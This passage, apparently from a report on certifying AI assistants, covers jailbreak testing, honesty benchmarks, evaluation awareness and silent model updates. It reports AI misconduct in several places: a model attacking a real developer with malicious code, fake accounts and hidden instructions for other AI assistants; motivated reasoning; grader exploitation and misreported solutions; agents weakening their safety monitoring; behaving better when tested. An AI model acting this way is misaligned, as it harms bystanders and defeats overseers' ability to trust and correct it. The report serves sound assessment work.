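A high blocking rate may also apply only to one known attack. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the US export controls of June followed the discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's new filter blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. It was reasonable to fix that technique first, but the figure doesn't show how well the filter would block new ones.

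### Hours of expert effort

AISI often measures how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests. By December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But one model took the experts 10 minutes, while another released six months later took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

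Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against especially well. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. A certificate that gave only the five-hour figure would make the model look about 30 times harder to break than it was on those other requests. A buyer also cannot judge a model's robustness from its general ability, because ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness in AISI's data.

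Hours are easy for buyers to understand, because they resemble the way people rate safes. They also reveal how hard the assessor looked, which a Common Criteria certificate usually does not. But the figure depends on who did the work, and one lucky idea can change it. For Fable 5.1, the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on hacking tasks without finding a universal jailbreak. If such discoveries came at a steady average rate, the rule of three would put the upper limit at

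3 ÷ 74 ≈ 0.04 an hour,

or one every 25 hours. So 74 fruitless hours do not show that a similar team would need more than 74 hours to succeed. In four sessions the testers did get a working exploit with the help of a second, less capable model, which a certificate for Fable 5.1 alone could easily leave out.

An expert-hours figure can also become obsolete suddenly. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once somebody has automated the work, the hours an expert used to need are a poor guide to the effort an attack takes.

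### Wording a defensible claim

No test described here would support certifying a language model as "robust" or "secure against prompt injection" without qualification, but an assessor could truthfully sign several narrower statements.

| Statement | What it has to specify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on a named test | The assessed version, the set of requests, the number of trials and failures, and the 95% bound | Requests unlike those in the set |
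| Success rate of a named attacker | The attacker's version, the tasks and the number of attempts | A stronger attacker or a different task |
| Expert effort | Hours, the testers' skills and access, the kinds of misuse, and whether they succeeded | A better team, or an automated method |
| Proved bound | The classifier, the kind and size of change, the share of inputs covered, and the confidence level | Any larger or different change |

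For the benefits assistant, the certificate might state that a named version, with named filters and instructions, never disclosed another person's record in 3,000 requests drawn at random from a published description. The disclosure rate for such requests would then be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A separate line could report that a named automated attacker, allowed 200 attempts per task, succeeded in 2% of attempts. The two figures should not be averaged, because the first describes ordinary use and the second an attack.

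The agency can then combine the second figure with the number of attacks it expects to receive. If claimants upload 2,000 documents a day and one in 1,000 contains a hidden attack, the assistant receives two attacks a day. If 2% of them succeed, the agency should expect a successful attack about every 25 days. If a new attacker raises the success rate to 50%, it should expect one every day. An agency that cannot tolerate this could remove the assistant's access to other people's files, so that a successful attack cannot disclose them.

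## What tests can show about honesty and controllability

If the benefits assistant leaks a claimant's file, an assessor can see the leak in its answer. A lie is harder to recognise because the assessor has to know both what the assistant said and what it represents as true. To test controllability, the assessor has to see how the assistant responds when a correction interferes with its task. In both cases, the assistant may behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested.

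### Separating lies from mistakes

An honest assistant can be wrong because its data is out of date. But suppose an assistant's instructions give the correct appeal deadline, 30 days, and also encourage it to keep the number of appeals low. If it then tells a claimant that the deadline is 20 days, it is lying.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test that separates lies from mistakes. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that somebody accept it as true. By "belief" they mean only the answer that the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards another one. The test has four steps:

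1. Choose a factual claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.
2. Put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state something false, for example while drafting a press statement.
3. Ask the model about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no claims, ask two related questions as well, to check that the answers fit together.
4. Have another AI model extract the answer from each reply, and compare the answer under pressure with the neutral one.

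If the two answers differ, the model has lied. If the model avoids taking a position under pressure, the test records an evasion. If its neutral answers are inconsistent, the test records that the model has no belief. Comparing the neutral answer with the known fact gives a separate score for accuracy.

Ren and colleagues ran 30 models through 1,500 such examples. The ten lying rates they list range from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation +0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A vendor therefore can't offer a high score on general knowledge as evidence of honesty, although the correlation doesn't prove that more computing power causes lying, since developers also train their models differently.

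### What a score of 96% includes

Scores have risen a great deal since then. The best models reach about 96% on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples. On the same leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% normally and 82% with extended reasoning switched on, so a certificate would have to state which setting the assessor tested.

The score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, which includes evasions and missing beliefs. Scale Labs puts these at about 25% to 35% of responses. If a model scores 96% and 30% of its responses fall into this group, it gives a clear answer in 70% of cases and lies in 4%, so the share of lies among its clear answers is

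4 ÷ 70 ≈ 5.7%.

A model that evaded every question would score 100%. The blog post *smarter models lie less* objects that models can raise their scores by becoming more evasive or less consistent. Whether evasion is harmless depends on the use. A benefits assistant does no harm by replying "please ask a caseworker" when it is under pressure to mislead, but it is useless if it always replies that way.

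The scoring may be too crude to distinguish between the top-scoring models. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. The disagreement rate of nearly 14% is much larger than the gap of a few points between the leading models. The examples were also written to trip up models from 2024, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models may do well on them for the same reason that they resist old attacks.

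*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 95.4% on the MASK honesty test, the same as the company's best earlier models. Its share of correct answers on a test of factual knowledge rose from about 46% to 70%. The model had learned many more facts without becoming measurably more honest, although MASK scores were already too close to 100% to show much improvement.

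In June 2026 *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previewed results for seven more new models. Two were much more honest than their computing power would have predicted, but several others were on or below the earlier trend, in which honesty fell as computing power rose. An authority therefore can't assume that a recent model is honest.

MASK covers only false statements, so an assistant that tells a claimant about the appeal deadline but leaves out the free legal help would pass. In some examples the prompt openly asks for a falsehood, and a model that complies follows its user's instructions and deceives somebody else. In the examples most relevant to the benefits agency, the system prompt contains the true facts and encourages the model to tell the user something different. These make up 27% of the leaderboard's test, and an assessor could easily write more of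 them about benefits.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Honesty also requires a model not to claim knowledge it lacks, and MASK hardly tests this. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests it more directly with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The firm reports how often a model gave a wrong answer rather than declining, as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly.

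Results differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, which may explain some of the difference.

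The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which buyers could easily misread as the share of all answers that are made up. Suppose one assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 40 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest. They give

10 × 0.59 = 5.9 and 60 × 0.11 = 6.6

wrong answers. The second assistant guesses far less readily but misinforms slightly more people. An agency needs both numbers, the guessing rate and the share of correct answers, preferably for questions about its own benefits.

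The guessing rate also doesn't distinguish bluffs from honest mistakes. A model that has learned a false date from its training data will state it confidently, and the test counts this the same as an invented date. Asking the same question several times would help distinguish the two, since an invented date will probably change from one answer to the next.

A related test uses questions with a false premise, such as how to claim a benefit that does not exist. Mythos Preview responded honestly to 80% of these, compared with 76% for the best earlier Claude model. This test is useful for the agency because claimants often misunderstand the rules, and an assistant that accepts a false premise can lead them to fill in the wrong form.

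### Testing whether a system accepts correction

The basic test of a stop button is to press it during a task and check every computer involved. The same approach works for the other parts of controllability. An authorised person can correct a fact or forbid a method partway through a task, and the assessor checks whether the system complies. A stop order should come while the system still has work to do, because stopping after the work is finished shows little. The assessor should also test the same order from someone without authority, for example in an uploaded document. If the benefits assistant obeys both orders, anyone who can upload a file can shut it down.

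Testers could ask the model whether it would stop, but its answer may not reliably predict what it does. The best evidence for this comes from an accident at AISI, the British institute that tests leading models.

### Mythos 5's attack on a real developer

In July 2026 AISI tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to press him into accepting it, and left hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants.

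iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the developer refused the code and that AISI found no resulting harm. The models' behaviour was partly due to the test's set-up. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had given them a task with no apparent solution, which pushed them towards more extreme methods, and had not told them to avoid manipulating people. Ordinary users also set impossible tasks and forget to prohibit certain methods, but they usually leave on the safeguards that were switched off for this test.

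Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if AISI had invented them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI still did not know when the model had understood that its actions were real. If the model really believed its targets were fake, the remedy might have been to give it clearer information.

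Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. They took the summary from just before the malicious submission, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they let Mythos 5 continue, with another program imitating the internet so that nothing could reach anybody. They also asked the model directly about the developer and the limits of the exercise.

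After about four pieces of information had been added, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. It still attacked, or prepared to attack, in every run, even with all 16 additions.

A direct prohibition had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. The prohibition was in the model's own notes, and it might carry more weight in the instructions, where a user would normally put it. Still, an agency should not let a system act unsupervised on other people's computers if it ignores a clear prohibition about one time in eight.

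Other models showed the same gap between words and conduct, though less strongly. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When models were asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in three of them.

The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding tool in his project, though many human programmers have such files. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning"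 and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

This complicates tests of honesty. MASK depends on a model having a stable belief that an assessor can compare with its statements, but Mythos 5 became more likely to call the developer simulated as its task went on. An assessor could therefore find one belief before the task and another halfway through. Anthropic still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment, published on the same day as AISI's findings. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic also found severe overreach.

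### The same test on eight models

Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July attack was a freak event. Each exercise had a permitted target and outsiders who were off limits. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|---|
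| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Little: it rarely suspected a test of its conduct |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | It stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fake |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | It ran out of working memory in 153 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | It stated in 24% of runs that its tools' results were fake |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | It suspected a test of its conduct more often than Mythos 5 |
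| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Same as Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Same as Opus 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles were its main reason for not attacking |

The zero for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly found no way to make an attack work. A more capable model with the same tendencies as GPT-5.5 might carry out the attack. Assessors therefore need access to a system's reasoning to find out why it stayed within its limits. Even for Opus 5.5, the 3/n upper bound on the true rate is 1% if all 300 runs were independent and 3% if each scenario counts once.

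The results also show how much a developer's general assessment can miss. In its June system card, Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code about seven times as often, although Opus 4.8 might have tried more often if it had not run out of memory. Anthropic did warn in the card that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that it was aware these actions were transgressive. A buyer who read only the overall comparison would have missed this warning, which was more useful. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misconduct from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

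None of these exercises included an order to shut down, so they are evidence only about limits and correction. An earlier AISI project tested for a different failure of control, in which a model secretly sabotages its assigned work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two of the models often refused the work. A refusal is inconvenient, but the person in charge knows about it and can give the job to somebody else.

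Similar problems have occurred outside tests. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened the safety monitoring they were under.

### Why recognising the test matters so much

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It does little damage to tests of ability, because recognising a test does not enable a model to solve a hard equation. Any capable model can easily tell the truth and stop when told, so tests of honesty and controllability measure whether it will. AISI describes this as a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what a model can do. Assessors have to assume that a model will behave in use as it did in the test, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently during it.

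Suspicion can distort a result in either direction. A model may attack because it thinks its surroundings are fake and nobody will get hurt, or behave unusually well because it thinks somebody is grading its conduct. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may therefore be too high, and the scores of the newer Claude models too low. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or greater awareness explains the newer models' good results. AISI's data cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations, because conduct improved as awareness increased.

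Models' awareness of being tested appears to be increasing. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the company's figures for four recent models, which are based on readings from inside the model as well as what it writes. Awareness of a test seemed to influence what the model did in 32% of test transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

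A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and never misbehaves in those. If its true rate of misconduct is *r*, the assessor will observe

m = (1 − a) × r, so r = m ÷ (1 − a).

If the model recognises 43% of the tests as tests (a = 43%), an observed misconduct rate of 1% means a true rate of about 1.8%, which is a tolerable error. If it recognises 90%, the true rate is 10%. Clean results also become weaker evidence. At a = 90%, 300 runs without misconduct would include only about 30 that the model took for real, so the upper bound on the true rate would rise from 1% to 10%. The error could be larger still, because models probably most easily recognise the tests that tempt them to do something outrageous.

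Few experiments have directly varied a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes one in which two models were given a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. In one of two conditions, the prompt began with an extra sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The added sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%, either because the model did not infer that its cheating would be measured or because the inference had little effect on its behaviour.

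Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on peralice's wider set of tempting tasks, while Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also exploited an accidental flaw in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. peralice concluded that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, except where the trap is recognisable. This work took only a few days, and the comparison with the extra sentence used one environment, so the exact numbers may not hold up. If the pattern does, a certificate based on the wider set would misleadingly suggest that Fable 5.2 cheats a third as often as Opus 5.5, when the two behave similarly in ordinary work.

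Fable 5.2 also nearly fooled Peralice, who was checking it. The model described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, but its explanations sounded so honest that Peralice at first thought the automatic grader had flagged it wrongly. An assessor should compare what a system reports about its work with the work itself, which in this case only requires reading the code.

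### More realistic tests

Evaluators can try to build tests that a model cannot tell from real use. Ren and colleagues took the simple precaution of avoiding names like "John Doe" and "ABC Company", which make a prompt look like an exercise. AISI went further by basing its replays on the record of a real incident, but it had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis because the model so often recognised the simulation.

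Realistic tests can put bystanders at risk, as the July incident shows. AISI's test was realistic partly because the internet and the developer were real. The institute no longer gives models open internet access by default in its hacking tests, which protects bystanders but probably makes it easier for models to recognise that they are being tested. A benefits agency can more easily make its tests both realistic and safe. It can copy its own assistant, fill the copy with invented claimants whose records look real, and send it the questions that people asked last month.

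A model could suspect that it was being tested even if the test were perfectly realistic. Mythos 5 called a real person simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model mentioned being in a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal work. They therefore recommend that assessors treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real. That seems right, because a vendor could otherwise dismiss any failed test by pointing to such a remark. Good behaviour by a suspicious model deserves less credit, because the model may behave well only while it suspects a test.

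### Looking inside the model

Instead of hiding the test, an assessor can try to find out whether the model noticed it. The simplest evidence is the reasoning the model writes before it acts. AISI had full access to this and considered it crucial, but the written reasoning can be incomplete. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it respects its limits) in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the share of runs in which Mythos 5 had noticed the test is uncertain.

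Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for awareness that never appears in its writing. Anthropic used this method to get the 43% for Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator examines the internal readings for each transcript, and another model scores from 1 to 10 how clearly they connect the awareness to something the tested model did. This improves on reading the transcript alone. But cheema points out that Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, which a buyer would need to know to correct the score. The method also depends on AI judges, and usually only the developer has the necessary access, so an outside assessor would have to trust the developer's result.

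### Evidence from real use

Records of what a system did in ordinary operation avoid much of the problem, because most of the time nobody is testing it, but they are hard to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases. It missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which the company discovered in August.

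Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. A scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is much better evidence than a few hundred staged runs, but it covers only what the scan could recognise. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's usual monitor would probably have missed one of the four, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

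Operating records also arrive too late to help an authority decide whether to list a new product, and by the time somebody finds a serious failure in them, the harm may already have happened. They are most useful for checking whether an earlier test result matches how the system behaves in practice.

### What an assessor could sign today

No current test would justify certifying an assistant as honest. An assessor could truthfully state, for example, that in 1,000 pressure tests about benefits, a named version with named settings and instructions contradicted the answers it gave without pressure in 2% of tests and evaded the question in 25%. The assessor could add that it guessed on 11% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The statement should also give the share of correct answers and describe the kinds of pressure used. It would not show whether the assistant misleads people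 by omission, or under pressures the assessor did not think of.

For controllability, the assessor could certify that authorised staff issued 300 stop orders at random points in unfinished tasks, and that all activity ended within five seconds each time. The failure rate for orders of that kind would be below 1% with 95% confidence, if the trials were independent and the assistant did not behave differently because it recognised them. Corrections and new limits would need their own figures, since an assistant may obey one kind of order but find reasons not to obey another. The assessor should also report how often the assistant showed signs of recognising the test, and whether its behaviour differed in those runs.

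The agency can reduce its dependence on the second condition by issuing some of the stop orders unannounced during normal work. It can also install an external switch that cuts off the assistant's access to other computers whether or not the assistant follows a stop order. An assessor can test that switch like any other piece of equipment, and evaluation awareness does not affect the result as long as the assistant cannot interfere with the switch.

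## How AI models change after they are assessed

An external switch works the same way whatever model is behind it, but a disclosure rate or an honesty score applies only to the version the assessor tested. Vendors of hosted AI often change their models every few weeks. Some changes come with a new name and an announcement, but others keep the old name, so the benefits agency could be running a different system from the one on the list without knowing it.

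### What changes, and how often

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the provider of a hosted model can change the weights, safety policies or equipment behind the same address. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) compared how nine AI developers and seven hosting companies disclose such changes. Their paper, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and Anthropic's *Release notes* give recent examples of most of these kinds of change.

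| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights, under the same name | Abraham and Bucknall found ten successive releases behind the name "deepseek-chat" in 19 months |
| System prompt | OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational in January 2026 |
| Filters | Microsoft's Azure adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface does not have |
| Effort setting | OpenAI accidentally cut GPT-5.2's "Extended" thinking time in January 2026 and restored it 25 days later |
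| Routing | Paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini instead |
| Compression by a host | Together AI runs the open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the format it uses |
| Customer fine-tuning | An agency trains a general model further on its own letters |
| Tools | Anthropic gave Claude the ability to send email through its Microsoft 365 connector in July 2026 |

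Compression, or quantisation, means storing the weights with fewer digits, which saves memory and can slightly alter the answers. Adding a tool can matter much more. For example, an assistant that could previously only read email might send a claimant's file to a stranger once it can also send email. In this case the agency's administrators had to switch on the new ability, so the agency could have refused it.

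Customers have less control over the system prompt in a vendor's own app. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says the company updates this prompt periodically and publishes one version of it, but not the versions used in other chats, such as those with web search. The updates do not apply to software that customers build on Claude, so an agency that builds its own avoids at least one source of change.

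Some changes happen without the developer intending them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or a bad update altered the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok. It also cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks.

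Developers also frequently release new versions under new names. Anthropic launched six versions of its Opus model between 24 November 2025 and 22 September 2026, at intervals of 42 to 73 days, with a median of 60. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 Sol arrived in two of its products on 22 September 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol followed seven days later. On 16 October OpenAI also changed GPT-6 Pro, without renaming it, so that several agents could work on parts of a task at once. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on one combined measure of ability has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. An agency that always wants the best model by that measure would have to switch about as often.

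### How long the newest version is on the list

Suppose a vendor releases a version on day 0, the authority lists it on day L, and the vendor replaces it on day T. The newest version is then on the list for T − L of every T days, which is a share of

max(0, 1 − L ÷ T).

The formula uses a maximum because the share cannot fall below zero. If assessment takes 30 days and versions last 60, the newest version is on the list half the time. If assessment takes 365 days, as a Common Criteria evaluation easily can, the newest version is never on the list. If versions last 60 days, the authority would have to finish each assessment in six days to keep the newest version on the list 90% of the time.

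Real intervals are uneven, but the formula works fairly well for Opus. With a 30-day lag, the newest Opus would have been on the list for 43, 40, 12, 27 and 30 days in the five intervals, or 152 of 302 days (50%). With a 60-day lag, the formula gives zero, but the actual dates give 23 days (8%) because two versions went more than 60 days before being replaced.

An agency does not have to use the newest version, but by the end of a 365-day assessment the vendor would have released about six newer ones and may have withdrawn the one on the list. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 and automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. It gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Customers who use a model through a programming interface often have more time, and the withdrawal date can depend on the seller. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface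 on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it as available until 10 September.

The formula also overstates how current the list is, because it counts only versions with new names. If the authority treated every change to a prompt or filter as a new version, T might be ten days, and a 30-day assessment would always end after the version it covered had been replaced.

### Assessing before release

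If the assessor starts P days before release, the remaining lag is max(0, L − P). A 30-day assessment that begins 30 days early therefore puts the new version on the list the day it is released. But the developer then has to finish the model a month earlier or launch it a month later.

Early assessment works only if the developer stops changing the model while the assessor tests it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic reported testing the final version of Claude Opus 4.7, but that some of the figures it reported for dangerous abilities were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest figure is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a danger, but it does not measure the version customers got.

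Urgent fixes cannot wait for an assessor. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Returning to an earlier version is the easiest emergency change for a list to handle, because the authority may already have assessed that version. An emergency change to a prompt or filter creates a combination that nobody has assessed. An agency using the system must then choose between the assessed version and the fixed one, as a Common Criteria customer does with a security patch.

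### The GPT-4o update and other changes in behaviour

The best-documented case of a developer's own checks failing is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A benefits assistant with this fault might agree with a claimant who insists he does not have to report a new job.

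The update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic was the model's fifth major update in about a year. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. An assessor who had approved each change separately would have missed this combined effect.

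OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A listing scheme that required a 30-day assessment before any change would have kept the faulty version in use for another month.

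This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became. But the company had a strong incentive to catch the problem before release, and far more data than an outside assessor usually gets. It has since added tests for sycophancy, which should help with this fault but not with faults that nobody has thought to test for.

Quality can also fall while the weights stay the same. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained in March and April 2026 that it had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* attributes part of the decline to a change on 4 March, when the company lowered the default effort from high to medium to reduce waiting times. It reversed the change on 7 April. A fault in how the program stored earlier work also contributed. On 16 April Anthropic added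 an instruction to be less wordy, which made the code worse, and removed it four days later. Customers who used the models directly through the programming interface were unaffected.

Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the complaints at first. InfoQ (2026) reported that staff were using different builds from the public and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Small drops are expensive to detect. If a system that solved 80% of tasks fell to 77%, an assessor who wanted an 80% chance of noticing, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about

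(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900 tasks

for each version. Users' records can help here. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, though Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in that analysis.

Earlier research shows how easily measurements of such changes can mislead. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Their first draft reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 98% to 2%. Critics pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that switched its usual answer from "yes" to "no" would appear to have lost an ability. Much of the apparent decline in its programming was due to formatting marks that the June version put around its code. Chauvin, Le Merrer and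 colleagues add in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the two versions were openly released as different models, so the study did not detect an unannounced update.

Even an improvement can cause mistakes if the people who use a system do not know about it. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that users gradually learn when to trust a system, and that an update can make this knowledge wrong. Caseworkers may have learned to check the assistant's answers about disability payments but not those about housing. If an update makes the assistant better on disability payments but worse on housing, they will check the wrong answers, even if its overall accuracy has gone up. Telling them about every small change would not help, because they would stop reading the notices.

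### Safety loss through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The benefits agency might use old letters to teach its assistant the house style. Even harmless examples like these may make a model less safe. *SafeTune* (2026) summarises earlier research in which a leading model complied with more harmful requests after training on an ordinary set of instructions with no harmful examples. One explanation is that a model's safe behaviour depends on a small part of what it has learned, which training for another task can overwrite.

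New training can also affect a model's answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o trained to write insecure code gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

Fine-tuning affects safety differently in different models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared general models with versions fine-tuned for medicine and found no significant overall safety benefit. UltraMedical's version was consistently safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs, and the effect on MedGemma depended on model size. Careful fine-tuning can evidently preserve or improve safety, but a buyer cannot assume that a medical model is safer with patients.

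One test may not be enough to show whether fine-tuning has changed a model's safety, since *SafeTune* cites evidence that published models from the same family can differ from one safety benchmark to another. An agency that has fine-tuned a listed model should therefore repeat all the tests it relies on. For the disclosure test, this means sending the 3,000 requests again, which takes little work compared with the original assessment because the requests are already written.

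### Checking which version a service runs

A verifiable version number would let customers tell whether they are using the model that was assessed. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offer some kind of versioned name, and seven publish numerical safety results. But only Anthropic named a fixed version that it had tested and that customers could call, and none of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, uses the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the company's interface offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so some scores may be debatable.

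#### Comparing outputs

A regulator can look for changes by sending a service the same request at different times. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and some services report the probability of each candidate for the next token. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 services and compared the average probabilities from one day to the next. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year per service. Laboratory tests used 290 altered models, many only slightly different from the originals. Given one changed and one unchanged model, the method's score would identify the changed one about 91.5% of the time.

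They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, which is

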